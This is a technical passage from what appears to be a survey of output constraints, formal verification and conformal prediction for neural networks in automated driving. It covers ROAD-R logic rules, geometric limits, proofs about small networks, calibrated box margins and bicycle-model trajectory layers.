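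A semantic probabilistic layer needs no such order. It calculates a probability for every combination of labels, sets the forbidden ones to zero and rescales the rest. If the two colour scores are independent probabilities, the initial probabilities are 0.42 for both colours, 0.28 for red alone, 0.18 for green alone and 0.12 for neither. Ruling out both colours together changes these to 0.48 for red alone, 0.31 for green alone and 0.21 for neither. The most likely answer is still red, but its probability is now below one half, and the planner can account for this uncertainty.

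The software package PiShield (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) makes it easy to add layers like the one in CCN+. Engineers write one rule per line in a text file, and the package builds a layer from the file that can be used during training, afterwards, or both. On ROAD-R, training with the layer raised the accuracy score from 28.8 to 30.3.

PiShield also accepts linear inequalities between numbers. In its worked example, a patient's highest recorded haemoglobin value must be at least as large as the lowest, which is written as `y_0 - y_1 >= 0`. A driving system could use the same inequality to keep the far edge of a box from being nearer than the near edge. However, Stoian and colleagues tested inequalities only on generated tables of data, not on detected objects.

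### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent results are less favourable to layers that fix one label after another. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) compared several methods on artificial tasks with an adjustable number of rules. At a medium density of rules, an ordinary network broke a rule in about 10% of its outputs. Exact repair, which replaces each output with the nearest permitted one, raised accuracy by 3.9%, while CCN+ raised it by only 1.0%. With 16,000 training examples, the gain from exact repair shrank to 1.7%, and CCN+ was 1.3% worse than the ordinary network. For numeric outputs, a related layer increased the error, and its preparation step timed out on the denser sets of rules.

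Exact repair never lowered accuracy on the label tasks, which follows from how Buleshnyi and colleagues score outputs. They count an output as correct only if every label is right, and the correct answer always satisfies the rules. An output that breaks a rule is already wrong, so repairing it cannot lower its score. On ROAD-R, where each label counts separately, a repair can remove a correct label, and the repair with the fewest changes did lower accuracy.

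The best method in the same comparison used no rules. It predicted the labels in sequence, taking the earlier ones into account. It gained 7.5%, and 1.1% of its outputs violated the rules. This is strong evidence that a suitable network can learn most rules from data. But the method does not guarantee that its outputs follow the rules, and Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding exact repair to it.

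Driving applications remain few. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of automated driving, lists only a handful of perception methods that use logical rules. One of them, for traffic signs, puts its rules into the training loss, which makes them soft constraints. Much of the other work uses ROAD-R, which has 22 videos. For instance, *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) uses it to test a component that starts from the detector's labels and searches for a set of labels that satisfies the rules.

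Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) also used ROAD-R as one of 18 tasks in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*. They had language models translate written descriptions into logical rules, then used those rules to train networks with semantic probabilistic layers. Only one of the three language models they tried this way produced usable rules for ROAD-R. With those rules, the network's F1 score, which combines missed labels and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.22, compared with 0.31 for the expert rules. Part of that gap may be chance, because on another task the same model's rules were logically equivalent to the experts' and the score was still 0.09 lower.

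### Rules that exclude real things

Some rules in ROAD-R exclude valid combinations of labels, even though every annotation satisfies them. One forbids labeling a traffic light both red and amber. British lights show both colors before they turn green, so the annotators must have given such lights only one of the two labels. Another rule forbids labeling a cyclist as braking, because the label "brake" refers partly to brake lights. A network constrained by this rule cannot use the label for a cyclist who is slowing down, so a planner has to infer this from the cyclist's changing speed.

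ROAD-R requires every box to have an agent label, but its ten agents do not include animals. If the detector draws a box around a horse, the layer must label the horse as a pedestrian, a bus or one of the other eight agents. The prediction stage then applies the wrong assumptions about how it will move, as happened with the pedestrian in Tempe. Adding an eleventh agent, "other", would solve the problem.

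The example file for PiShield requires every traffic light to be red, yellow or green. During a power cut, a layer with this rule must either assign the light a colour it isn't showing or fail to label it as a traffic light. The file needs a label for "off or unknown", and the planner should treat the junction as one without signals when it receives that label.

Translating a rule from words into logic can also introduce errors. Bortolotti and colleagues illustrate their method with the rule that a car can move forward if the light is green and the road is clear. Their formula, however, does not allow the car to stay where it is under those conditions, so "can" has become "must". A car that waits at a green light to let an ambulance pass would violate it.

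Engineers can find some of these mistakes by recording the detector's scores before any correction. If the detector gives high scores to the same forbidden combination for several seconds, the rule may be wrong.

### Size, position and speed

Limits can also apply to the geometry of a detected object. For example, a lorry has a maximum width, vehicles stand on the road, and objects don't jump 20 m between two camera frames. Each of these rules has exceptions. The limits below are illustrative.

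A width limit of 2.6 m suits an upright European lorry, which is usually about 2.5 m wide and up to 4 m high, but not one lying on its side along the road, which can be 4 m wide. If a constraint layer clips the box to 2.6 m, it leaves up to 0.7 m of the lorry uncovered on each side, and the planner may try to drive through that space. The system should instead keep the measured box and drop the lorry label. This requires the rule "not a lorry, or at most 2.6 m wide" and a label for unknown obstacles that has no width limit. The "or" makes the permitted set non-convex, which rules out most of the constructions in the previous section. MultiplexNet, which Giunchiglia and colleagues describe, handles such alternatives between linear limits by giving each alternative its own output transformation.

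Contact with the ground matters most for camera systems, which can estimate distance from the point where an object meets the road. Suppose a crane holds a load 1 m above the road, 20 m ahead of a camera mounted at a height of 1.5 m. The line from the camera through the load's lower edge reaches the road at

$$20 \cdot \frac{1.5}{1.5 - 1.0} = 60 \text{ m}$$

A layer that forces the load onto the ground along this line places it 40 m too far away. A lowered barrier at a level crossing causes the same error and is much more common. If the ground-based distance disagrees with the distance from radar or lidar, the system should use the radar or lidar distance. It should also treat anything that hangs lower than the car's roof as an obstacle.

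A position limit can require each object to lie within the sensor's range and field of view. This fails when a 16 m lorry is overtaking the ego vehicle and a forward camera captures only the lorry's front, because the lorry's centre is still outside the picture. Enforcing the limit moves the centre into the picture and shifts the whole box forward, perhaps by several metres, so the lane beside the ego vehicle appears free while the trailer still occupies it. The limit should apply only to the visible part of the object, and the system should treat the space behind that part as occupied until another sensor covers it.

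Speed limits apply to tracks, which link detections of the same object across frames. If the limit for pedestrians is 3 m/s, a tracker that runs ten times a second allows them 0.3 m per frame. A person riding an electric scooter at 25 km/h covers 0.69 m per frame. If the rider is mislabeled as a pedestrian and a layer clips each step to the limit, the track falls behind by 0.39 m per frame, or almost 4 m after one second, so the system brakes for a place the rider has already left. The layer should keep the measured position and change the label. If no road user could have moved that far in one frame, the detection probably belongs to a different object, and the tracker should start a new track for it.

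A detection may violate a geometric limit because the object is unusual or because the network made an error, and the violation alone does not show which. The wider boxes with statistical coverage described in the next section allow for ordinary measurement errors, but not for an error of 40 m. Braking for every implausible detection would also be unsafe, since false emergency braking was one of the hazards in Tesla's recall. An independent sensor can often show whether the detection is correct. Without one, the system can wait to see whether the object persists, but at 14 m/s the car travels 4.2 m in even three frames. The system should therefore stop accelerating as soon as a detection violates the limit.

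## What can be established about a perception network after it has been trained?

A constraint layer can keep a steering angle between 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right, but it permits both extremes on every road. To rule out hard left steering on a right-hand bend, engineers have to show how the network's output depends on the scene. To rely on a distance estimate of 40 m, they need a bound on its error. Limiting the output range doesn't establish either of these, so they have to examine the trained network itself. They can try to prove a property of it or measure its errors on data held back from training.

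### Proofs about numeric inputs

Proofs are easiest when every input is a number with a known meaning. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that suggests manoeuvres on a motorway. Its 84 inputs describe the ego vehicle's speed, the nearest vehicles in each direction and the road. Its output is a probability distribution over sideways velocity and forward acceleration. The safety rule was that the mean of this distribution must not have a large leftward velocity when another vehicle is on the left. Whether a vehicle is on the left depends on a few of the 84 inputs, so the rule can be stated exactly in mathematical form.

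The proof relies on the most common type of neuron, which outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise outputs its input unchanged. If we fix which neurons output zero, the whole network is a linear formula. Cheng and colleagues encoded the network as linear constraints with one on-off variable per neuron, then used a solver to search for the highest leftward velocity the network could produce for any input with a vehicle on the left. Four layers of 10 neurons have about a trillion on-off patterns, and four layers of 60 have about 10⁷². A solver can discard many patterns at once, but the search still becomes slow as the network grows.

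| Hidden neurons | Highest mean velocity towards an occupied left lane | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5 s |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 m/s | 9 min |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 s |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 m/s | 11 min |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 m/s | 3.7 h |
| 4 × 60 | Not found; proved to be at most 3 m/s | 3.1 h for the proof |

All these networks learned from the same data, which Cheng and colleagues had checked for dangerous lane changes, but their worst velocities differ by a factor of more than four, and some of the networks failed the safety rule. Evidently, the trained network must be checked even when its training data is clean. The bound for the largest network is also too weak to be useful, because a car 0.85 m from the lane marking would cross it in about 0.3 s at 3 m/s.

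The proof takes the list of surrounding vehicles as given. If perception misses the vehicle on the left, the condition is false and the proof allows the lane change. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) has the same restriction. It covers two networks that control a car driving straight along a simulated motorway and fully describes the situations in which they act unsafely, but neither network uses camera images.

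### A learned description of the scene

Nobody can write down a condition such as "the road bends to the right" for camera images, because no known formula in the pixel values is true for exactly the images that meet it. The road can bend right in sunshine or in rain, with white or yellow markings, or half hidden behind a lorry, and the pixel values are completely different in each case. Proving the rule for all possible images doesn't work either, because most combinations of pixel values look like nothing a camera would record. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports that such attempts always end in counterexamples that experts reject, such as images without any texture.

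Researchers worked on a network that Audi had developed as a backup system. It takes a camera image and computes the next waypoint for the car and the direction the car should face there. To describe the scene, the researchers trained a small detector on images that people had labelled as showing a right-hand bend or not. The detector's inputs are the values of neurons in one of the waypoint network's last layers, not the image itself. "The road bends right" and "the waypoint is far to the left" can therefore both be expressed as conditions on the same small set of neuron values.

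A solver then searches for values of these neurons at which the detector reports a right-hand bend while the remaining layers produce a waypoint far to the left. If no such values exist, no image can cause that combination, because an image affects the waypoint only through these neurons. The proof therefore doesn't need to cover the earlier layers, which may contain millions of neurons.

If the neurons could take any values, the solver would find combinations that never occur in practice. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded the range of each neuron over the training images. In their example, a neuron varies between −0.1 and 0.6, and the proof assumes that it stays within that range. Separate ranges often allowed too many combinations, so in some cases they also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons. If two neurons each vary between 0 and 1 but never differ by more than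 0.2, the recorded difference excludes the combination (0, 1). In the car, a run-time monitor checks these assumptions for every image. If a value falls outside its recorded range, the monitor issues a warning, because the proof does not apply to that image.

Under these assumptions, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right, but they could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on. They suspect a weakness in the network, although the solver may instead have found neuron values that no real image produces. Driving straight on in a bend also takes the car out of its lane, though slightly later than steering far to the left.

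For some scene properties, the method failed at the outset. A detector trained to recognise traffic in the adjacent lanes did hardly better than chance. The paper's explanation is that a network discards information it doesn't need for its output, so its last layers may contain almost nothing about neighbouring cars. If that is right, the waypoint hardly depends on whether a car is alongside, and another component has to check the adjacent lane.

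The weakest part of the argument is the learned detector, because the proof covers only images that it classifies correctly. Cheng and colleagues propose subtracting the probability of a missed bend from the guarantee. Suppose a tenth of all images show a right-hand bend and the detector misses 1% of those. The missed bends make up 0.1% of all images, so the guarantee would be 99.9%. For images of bends, where the rule matters, it would be only 99%. The monitor doesn't help, since every neuron can be within its range while the detector is wrong. The data for the proof also came from a single stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, though in varying weather and lanes. A country road with tight bends would need new data and a new proof.

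### Bounds around known images

Another kind of proof, which doesn't require describing the scene, starts from one known image and bounds how much the output can change if every pixel changes slightly. Wang, Huang and colleagues did this in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems* for small networks that read a handwritten digit and output a number near 0 if it is even and near 1 if it is odd. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.01. For the best of three networks, the proven bound on the change in output was about 0.1 on average over 100 images, and 0.29 for the worst image. Whether that is small enough depends on the controller. In their separate motor-control example, they could prove safety with estimation errors of 0.05 but not of 0.1.

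These bounds apply to the change in the output. Wang and colleagues assume that the estimate for the undisturbed image is exactly right, and they note that bounding the network's own inaccuracy is generally very hard. If an obstacle is 15 m away and the network places it at 165 m, such a proof can only show that small disturbances leave the estimate near 165 m.

Cheng (2019), in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, changed the training to tie the bound to the correct answer. Labels are imprecise. When people marked the centre of a lane twice in the same 1,280-pixel-wide image, their two marks often differed by 10 pixels. Cheng therefore counted any prediction within a tolerance, Δ, of the label as correct. The training also allows each neuron in a late layer to vary by up to κ and calculates the range of outputs that could result. Suppose the tolerance allows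 outputs from −1 to 4 and the calculated range is −2 to 5.5. The range exceeds the tolerance by 1 at the lower end and 1.5 at the upper end, and the loss uses the average, 1.25.

If this loss reaches zero for a training image, every new image with late-layer values within κ of that image's values gets an output within Δ of the training image's label. The theorem does not ensure that this label is correct for the new image. Two roads with different lane centres can produce similar neuron values, particularly if the network has discarded the detail that distinguishes them. Cheng reports that the total loss never approached zero in practice, so the guarantee did not hold for every training image.

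Cheng retrained the six best of 20 lane-centre networks with a tolerance of 10 pixels. For some of them, many images then needed a stronger disturbance to move the prediction by 80 pixels. For at least one, retraining made little difference. The disturbances came from a simple one-step method, and a more thorough search would probably have found weaker ones with the same effect.

In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) tried to apply such methods to a new network. They built a track from Lego road plates, took 385 pictures of it from a small robot car, and trained a network to locate the centre of the track. To make verification easier, they reduced the pictures to 112 × 112 grey pixels and kept the network to about 234,000 weights. They wanted to prove that a slight change to a picture cannot move the predicted centre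 by more than a set distance. They trained one version of the network on the pictures alone and another with an added penalty for violating this property.

The penalty greatly increased how often the predictions satisfied the property, but, like any soft constraint, it did not guarantee compliance. The verification tools did not provide that guarantee either. α,β-CROWN, which had won recent verification competitions, was designed mainly for networks that output labels, and the team found it unsuitable for coordinates without modification. Of four other tools they managed to install, two could not process the network's layers, one stopped with an error, and one returned "unknown".

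A sixth tool did produce bounds. For one picture, with changes of up to 0.001 in the normalised pixel values, it placed the horizontal coordinate between 9 and 107 for the ordinary network and between 8 and 107 for the one trained with the penalty. With changes of up to 0.01, the bounds for both networks were 1 and 112, the full width of the picture. The network's last layer already guaranteed those bounds, because it can only produce values in a fixed interval. Bukhari and colleagues attribute the wide bounds to the network's sensitivity to small changes. The cause may equally be coarse estimates by the tool, since a bound can be far wider than the range of outputs that actually occur.

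### A margin from held-out cases

Conformal prediction requires no access to the network's weights. Suppose a network estimates distances, and engineers have 999 held-out cases in which they know the true distance. They sort the 999 errors by size and use the 990th smallest as a margin. If it is 1.8 m, the system reports a distance of 40 m as 38.2 to 41.8 m. In general, with *n* cases and a target error rate α, the margin is the error with rank

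$$k = \lceil (1 - \alpha)(n + 1) \rceil$$

which is 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 here. The brackets mean rounding up. The reasoning is simple. If the next case comes from the same conditions as the 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a probability of at least 990 in 1,000 of being no larger than the margin.

This argument works for any network and any distribution of errors, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that the new case must be statistically indistinguishable from the held-out ones. A thousand consecutive video frames of the same lorry do not qualify, because they amount to little more than one case. Stricter targets also require many more held-out cases, from at least 99 for a target of 1% to at least 999,999 for one in a million.

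The 99% guarantee holds on average over possible sets of held-out cases and over objects. With 999 held-out cases, the true rate for a particular margin typically differs from 99% by about 0.3 percentage points. If cyclists at night make up 1% of all cases, the margin could be too small for every one of them without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also does not limit the size of the remaining errors. If one estimate in a thousand is wrong by 150 m, the 990th smallest error can still be 1.8 m.

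Engineers can calibrate a separate margin for each type of object if they have enough cases of each. But in operation, the predicted type may be wrong. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a system that first predicts a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, then uses the widest margin among those labels. If an object could be a pedestrian or a cyclist, it gets the larger of the two margins.

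For some quantities, only one direction of error is dangerous. For example, a network that predicts the ego vehicle's stopping distance should not underestimate it. Engineers can sort the signed errors (true distance minus predicted distance) and add the 990th smallest to every prediction. The shifted prediction is then at least the true distance in 99% of cases. Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta (2020) derived a high-probability guarantee for such shifted networks. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) lists their work among the aerospace applications of the method. The guarantee comes from the shift and the data, so it has the same conditions as any other conformal margin.

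### Runways, railway signals and missed objects

A box encloses an object only if all four of its edges are far enough out. The usual method divides the permitted error rate among the edges. For a 1% target, each edge gets 0.25%, and with 999 cases the margin for each edge is the 998th smallest error instead of the 990th.

Zouzou and colleagues applied this to a planned landing system that draws a box around the runway in a camera image, crops the image to that box, and calculates the aircraft's position from the runway's corners. If the box cuts off corners, the position becomes unreliable. They tested two standard detectors, small versions of YOLOv5 and YOLOv6. The detectors scored 96.9 and 98.1 out of 100 on the usual accuracy measure, which only requires the predicted and true boxes to overlap sufficiently. When a detection also had to enclose the whole runway, as this task requires,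 the scores fell to 0.8 and 1.3.

Zouzou and colleagues then enlarged the boxes with a target of 70% coverage. Depending on the detector and the type of margin, between 73.9% and 77.1% of the boxes enclosed the runway, with an average margin of 7 to 12 pixels per side. Coverage probably exceeded the target because errors on different edges often occur together, which makes dividing the error rate by four conservative. Even so, about a quarter of the enlarged boxes still cut off part of the runway, which is far too many for a landing. A stricter target would need larger boxes, and Zouzou and colleagues do not report how large.

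*Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) enlarged a detector's predicted boxes with the target that 90% of them would enclose the whole signal. Before enlargement, 10.6% did. A fixed margin in pixels raised this to 92.1%, and a margin proportional to the size of the box raised it to 89.4%. These percentages exclude signals that the detector missed. If a detector finds 80% of all signals and its boxes enclose 90% of those, only 72% of all signals are enclosed.

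For a car, missing a pedestrian is much worse than drawing a box that is slightly too small. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares conformal methods for detection and concludes that coverage of matched detections does not count missed objects. To include them, engineers can lower the score threshold for accepting detections until the share of missed objects in the held-out images is below the target by a small margin that depends on the number of images. With 999 images and a target of 1%, the measured share may be at most about 0.9%.

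A lower threshold also lets through more false detections, which can cause unnecessary braking. Neither lowering the threshold nor enlarging the boxes can recover an object for which the detector produces no box at any score. In one railway study that *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* discusses, two of three detectors could not meet the target however large the boxes became, because they produced no boxes in some images.

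### How far to enlarge a box

*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) suggests calling a pedestrian detection safe if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box, because the planner may use any space outside the predicted box. In *Unaligned but Safe* (2022), Schuster, Seferis and colleagues calculated how much enlargement is enough for the predicted box to contain the labelled one, given the detector's intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

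Suppose the predicted box is 2 m wide and the overlap is at least 0.8. The total area is at least as large as the true box, so the shared area is at least 0.8 times the true box. Turned round, the true box is at most 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as large as the shared part. In the worst case, the entire difference is in the width. The shared part can be at most 2 m wide, because it lies inside the predicted box, so the true box can be at most 2.5 m wide. All of the extra 0.5 m may lie on one side. The true edge is therefore at most 0.5 m outside the predicted one, and since the system doesn't know on which side, it has to add 0.5 m to both. The enlarged box is 3 m wide, 1.5 times the original. For any minimum overlap α, the factor is

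$$k = \frac{2 - \alpha}{\alpha}$$

Schuster and colleagues prove that this factor is the smallest that always suffices. They also measured how much enlargement a detector needed for cars in driving-simulator images. The table applies their factors to a box 2 m wide.

| Minimum overlap | Proven sufficient width | Largest width needed in the data | Average width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 m | 4.5 m | 2.15 m |
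| 0.7 | 3.7 m | 3.2 m | 2.11 m |
| 0.8 | 3.0 m | 2.9 m | 2.09 m |
| 0.9 | 2.4 m | 2.3 m | 2.05 m |

The usual accuracy scores, including those for ROAD-R, require an overlap of 0.5, but a planner could hardly use the resulting boxes, which are three times as wide as the objects. The result is more practical at 0.8, especially as planners keep some distance from obstacles anyway. A constant clearance of 0.5 m already covers the worst case for the 2 m box, but a 7 m long car standing across the road would need 1.75 m on each side.

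The theorem is exact, but nobody can prove its premise, because calculating the overlap requires the true box, which is available only in labelled data. Measurements by Schuster and colleagues show that the premise can fail even there. Among detections with an overlap of at least 0.7, one box had to be enlarged by a factor of 1.59 to contain the car. Its overlap must therefore have been below 0.8, and a factor of 1.5 would have left part of the car outside. This happened on the detector's training images, where errors should be smallest.

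If the overlap reaches 0.8 for 99% of detected objects in tests, the enlarged boxes enclose at least 99% of those objects. Calibrating the margins directly can give the same rate with smaller boxes, since the average car in the table needed less than 0.1 m of extra width. The theorem is more useful for setting a requirement before any data exists, because a supplier can use it to calculate how much overlap a given planner needs.

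### Proofs and coverage compared

| Evidence | Size of network | Scenes covered | When conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof with numeric inputs | Up to a few hundred neurons in the motorway study | Every input that meets the condition | Still true, but only for the vehicles that perception reports |
| Proof over the last layers | Any size before those layers | Images that the learned detector recognises | The monitor may warn, but the detector can fail unnoticed |
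| Proof around an image | No useful bound at 234,000 weights in the Lego study | Slight changes to known images | Does not cover the new images |
| Conformal margin | Full-size detectors | Average over conditions like those in the held-out data | The rate may no longer hold, and nothing warns of it |

Statistical coverage is easier to apply to large networks than formal proof is. YOLOv5-small has about seven million weights, thirty times as many as the Lego network, and calibrating it required only its outputs on labelled images. The 2025 proofs for motorway control avoid the problem of size by leaving out the camera. The methods described here still cannot produce a full proof about a modern camera detector, from pixels to boxes, and nobody has a formula for the scenes such a proof should cover.

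Proofs handle rare situations better than conformal margins do. The solver in the motorway study considered every arrangement of vehicles, including ones that no test drive had encountered, whereas a conformal margin reflects only what was in the data. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* found only one earlier conformal method aimed at bad driving conditions, AR-CP. It produces a set of possible labels for each road user and replaces a large set with a broader term. Its published coverage combines all conditions, which can hide poor coverage in bad weather. For example, if 5% of images show fog, coverage of 92% in clear weather and 52% in fog still averages 90%.

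Zouzou and colleagues mention newer variants that combine proofs with statistical coverage. These use networks with a proven limit on how much the output can change for a given change in the input, and they widen the margin to allow for disturbances up to a set size. This covers slight changes to the pixels but not fog, which changes an image far more.

Engineers can test whether a margin still holds by labelling new recordings. If the margins are guaranteed to hold for 99% of objects, and 30 of 1,000 independent new objects fall outside them instead of about 10, the conditions have almost certainly changed. But the labels are available only after the drive, so this test cannot detect the change while the car is still in the fog.

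## How are predicted trajectories kept within what vehicles can do?

Unlike camera images, a car's motion follows a few known equations, so engineers can build limits on motion into the network that predicts other vehicles' paths or the one that plans the ego vehicle's path.

### Why predicted positions can be impossible

Most prediction networks output a list of future positions. Cui and colleagues at Uber's self-driving division used 60 positions, a tenth of a second apart. Such a network treats the car as a point, and its last layer does not constrain successive positions relative to each other. The planner also needs the car's heading, because a car standing across the road blocks more of it than one standing lengthwise. Software usually calculates the heading from the line between two successive positions.

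When a vehicle moves slowly, small errors in its predicted position cause large errors in heading. A car traveling at 1 m/s moves 0.1 m per step. If one predicted position is 5 cm too far to the left, the computed heading is off by 27 degrees and swings back a moment later, which no car can do. In Cui and colleagues' test, 26% of the predicted paths were undrivable, and they attribute most of these to this effect in slow or stopping vehicles. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the predictions put a car in an implausible place.

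### A vehicle model as the last layer

Their remedy is to have the network output an acceleration *a* and a steering angle *γ* for each step. The last layer clips both to their bounds, 8 m/s² and 45 degrees in either direction, and feeds them into the bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel in the middle of the car. From the current position (*x*, *y*), heading *ψ* and speed *v*, the model computes the next ones:

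$$\beta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{l_r}{l_f + l_r}\tan\gamma\right)$$

$$x' = x + v\cos(\psi+\beta)\,\Delta t, \qquad y' = y + v\sin(\psi+\beta)\,\Delta t$$

$$\psi' = \psi + \frac{v}{l_r}\sin\beta\,\Delta t, \qquad v' = v + a\,\Delta t$$

Here *l_f* and *l_r* are the distances from the car's centre to the front and rear wheels, and *β* is the angle between the direction the centre moves and the direction the car points. If both distances are 1.4 m, a car at 10 m/s with 5 degrees of steering moves 1 m and turns 1.8 degrees in a tenth of a second. The layer repeats the calculation 60 times, starting from the state the tracker outputs.

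This is a parametrisation like those described earlier. The set of drivable six-second paths has a complicated curved shape, but it can be described by one interval for acceleration and one for steering at each step. Training can still compare predicted positions with recorded ones, because the gradient passes through the equations, so it doesn't need labels for other cars' steering angles.

Cui and colleagues trained and tested the networks on 240 hours of driving in several US cities. The table gives the results for predictions six seconds ahead.

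| What the network outputs | Position error | Heading error | Undrivable paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 4.25 m | 7.69° | 26.0% |
| Positions and headings | 4.32 m | 7.09° | 20.7% |
| A straight line at constant speed | 5.79 m | 8.00° | 0% |
| Controls for a model with constant turning rate and acceleration | 4.61 m | 8.68° | 0% |
| Controls for the bicycle model | 4.21 m | 4.92° | 0% |

The bicycle model reduced the heading error by more than a third and left the position error practically unchanged. Part of the heading gain may come from the test, because the reference data came from a tracker that used the same bicycle equations and so probably suited this network better than the others. The straight line is always drivable but has the largest position error in the table, so a vehicle model at the output helps only if it is also flexible enough to follow real driving.

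### Limits that depend on speed

The zero in the last row follows from the design. Cui and colleagues call a path undrivable if its turning radius falls below about 3 m, the turning radius of a midsize car at 45 degrees of steering. A layer that clips steering at 45 degrees therefore cannot produce a path that counts as undrivable.

At higher speeds the test is far too lenient. A car travelling at speed *v* around a curve of radius *R* has a lateral acceleration of *v*²/*R*. At 15 m/s and a radius of 3 m, that is 75 m/s², almost ten times what tyres can provide on dry asphalt. The network could predict such a turn and still satisfy its constraint.

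A limit on lateral acceleration excludes it. With a maximum of 4 m/s², which leaves a wide margin on a dry road, the tightest radius at 15 m/s is

$$R_{min} = \frac{v^2}{a_{lat}} = \frac{15^2}{4} \approx 56 \text{ m}$$

In the bicycle model above, this radius needs only about 3 degrees of steering. The steering bound therefore has to shrink as the speed rises. This is easy to implement because the layer already has the speed from the previous step when it clips the next steering angle.

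The same limit determines how far a car can move sideways. Starting from straight travel, it covers at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4 \cdot 1^2 = 2 \text{ m}$$

in one second, so a prediction that puts it in the middle of the next lane a second later is impossible. Even 2 m assumes that the driver reaches the full steering angle instantly. If the lateral acceleration builds up evenly over half a second, the car moves about 1.2 m. The layer of Cui and colleagues bounds the steering angle but not its rate of change, so it also permits a swing from full left to full right within a tenth of a second.

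The acceleration bound is also too loose. A midsize car can brake at 8 m/s², but a car that accelerated at that rate from standstill would reach 173 km/h in six seconds. The equations also don't stop the speed at zero, so a car that keeps braking eventually drives backwards. Cui and colleagues observed this error in a different network, which fitted a curve with constant acceleration to a car stopping at a red light. Their own network predicted a smooth stop in that case, but this behavior was learned and not guaranteed. Separate bounds for braking and accelerating, a minimum speed of zero and a limit on the steering rate would fix these problems with almost no extra computation.

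The bounds can be tighter for the ego vehicle than for other vehicles, because the network must still be able to predict other drivers' emergency swerves. Excluding extreme manoeuvres from the ego vehicle's own plans does little harm in ordinary traffic.

### Choosing from a library

The main alternative is to let the network choose from a list of trajectories. Phan-Minh, Grigore and colleagues (2019), in *CoverNet*, left physically impossible trajectories out of the list, so the network cannot output one. *Motion Prediction using Trajectory Sets and Self-Driving Domain Knowledge* (2020) describes how engineers select a varied set from a larger collection of representative trajectories, and how a softmax assigns a probability to each trajectory in the set. During training, the trajectory closest to the one the car actually drove counts as the correct answer.

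A list also avoids averaging the paths to the left and right of a parked van, because the network gives each its own probability.

The guarantee holds only if the trajectory suits the vehicle's current speed. A trajectory recorded at 15 m/s starts with a step of 1.5 m, which is impossible for a car travelling at 5 m/s, even though a real car drove it. Phan-Minh and colleagues can also generate the list from the vehicle's current state. They present this as a gain in efficiency, but it also prevents impossible first steps.

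A planner that chooses from a list of trajectories is limited by the list's resolution. If the closest entry ends 1 m from where the car will go, training cannot remove that error. The simplest training method also treats an entry 10 cm from the correct one as just as wrong as a U-turn. *SparseDriveV2* (2026), a planner of this type, grades its candidates by their distance from the recorded trajectory and obtains many of them by combining parts, including separate speed profiles. Each combination must be checked, because parts that are ordinary separately can be impossible together. For example, taking a curve with a radius of 20 m at 15 m/s requires a lateral acceleration of 11 m/s², more than the tyres can provide.

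### Keeping "cut in" and "pass" apart

Constraints can also specify which manoeuvre a predicted trajectory represents. On a motorway, for example, a car in the neighbouring lane may stay there or cut in ahead of the ego vehicle. A network that predicts one path for each case often learns two nearly identical paths, which is useless to a planner. In his thesis, Brosowsky tested whether an output constraint prevents this.

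His network receives up to six seconds of measurements and predicts a "cut in" path and a "pass" path for the next three seconds, with a probability for each. The hard constraint sets a minimum sideways gap between them, which grows with time *t*. A constraint layer computes the sideways position of the "cut in" path from that of the "pass" path:

$$y_{cut} = y_{pass} \pm \left[0.7\,(t/3)^2 + e^{z}\right]$$

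The raw output *z* can be any number, but *e^z* is always positive, so the gap is at least 0.08 m after one second, 0.31 m after two and 0.7 m after three. The sign depends on which side of the ego vehicle the other car is driving. For comparison, Brosowsky trained a network with a soft constraint, a penalty that grew as the average gap moved further above or below 0.75 m.

The data came from test drives in ten European countries. Software extracted 1,856 cut-ins and the same number of passes, and people checked the labels of the validation and test scenes. Brosowsky set the alarm threshold so that at least 94% of predicted cut-ins were real. The table shows averages over five training runs.

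| Measure | No constraint | Soft constraint | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cut-ins predicted | 95.3% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| Warning time | 2.70 s | 2.74 s | 2.77 s |
| Average position error | 1.58 m | 1.63 m | 1.56 m |
| Average sideways gap | 0.58 m | 0.65 m | 0.61 m |
| Sideways gap after 3 s | 1.33 m | 1.34 m | 1.41 m |

All three networks did much better than a simple rule that flags a cut-in once the car's centre is within 20 cm of the lane marking. The rule caught 68.7% of the cut-ins and gave one second of warning.

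Brosowsky concludes that the hard constraint performed best overall, but the differences are too small to support much of a ranking. The warning time varied by 0.07 to 0.09 s between runs, about as much as the gain over the network without a constraint. The hard constraint widened the final gap by 8 cm, but the gap was already 1.33 m without a constraint, almost twice the required minimum, so on average the layer had little to correct. The soft constraint produced the widest average gap and a slightly larger position error, though the increase in error is also within the variation between runs.

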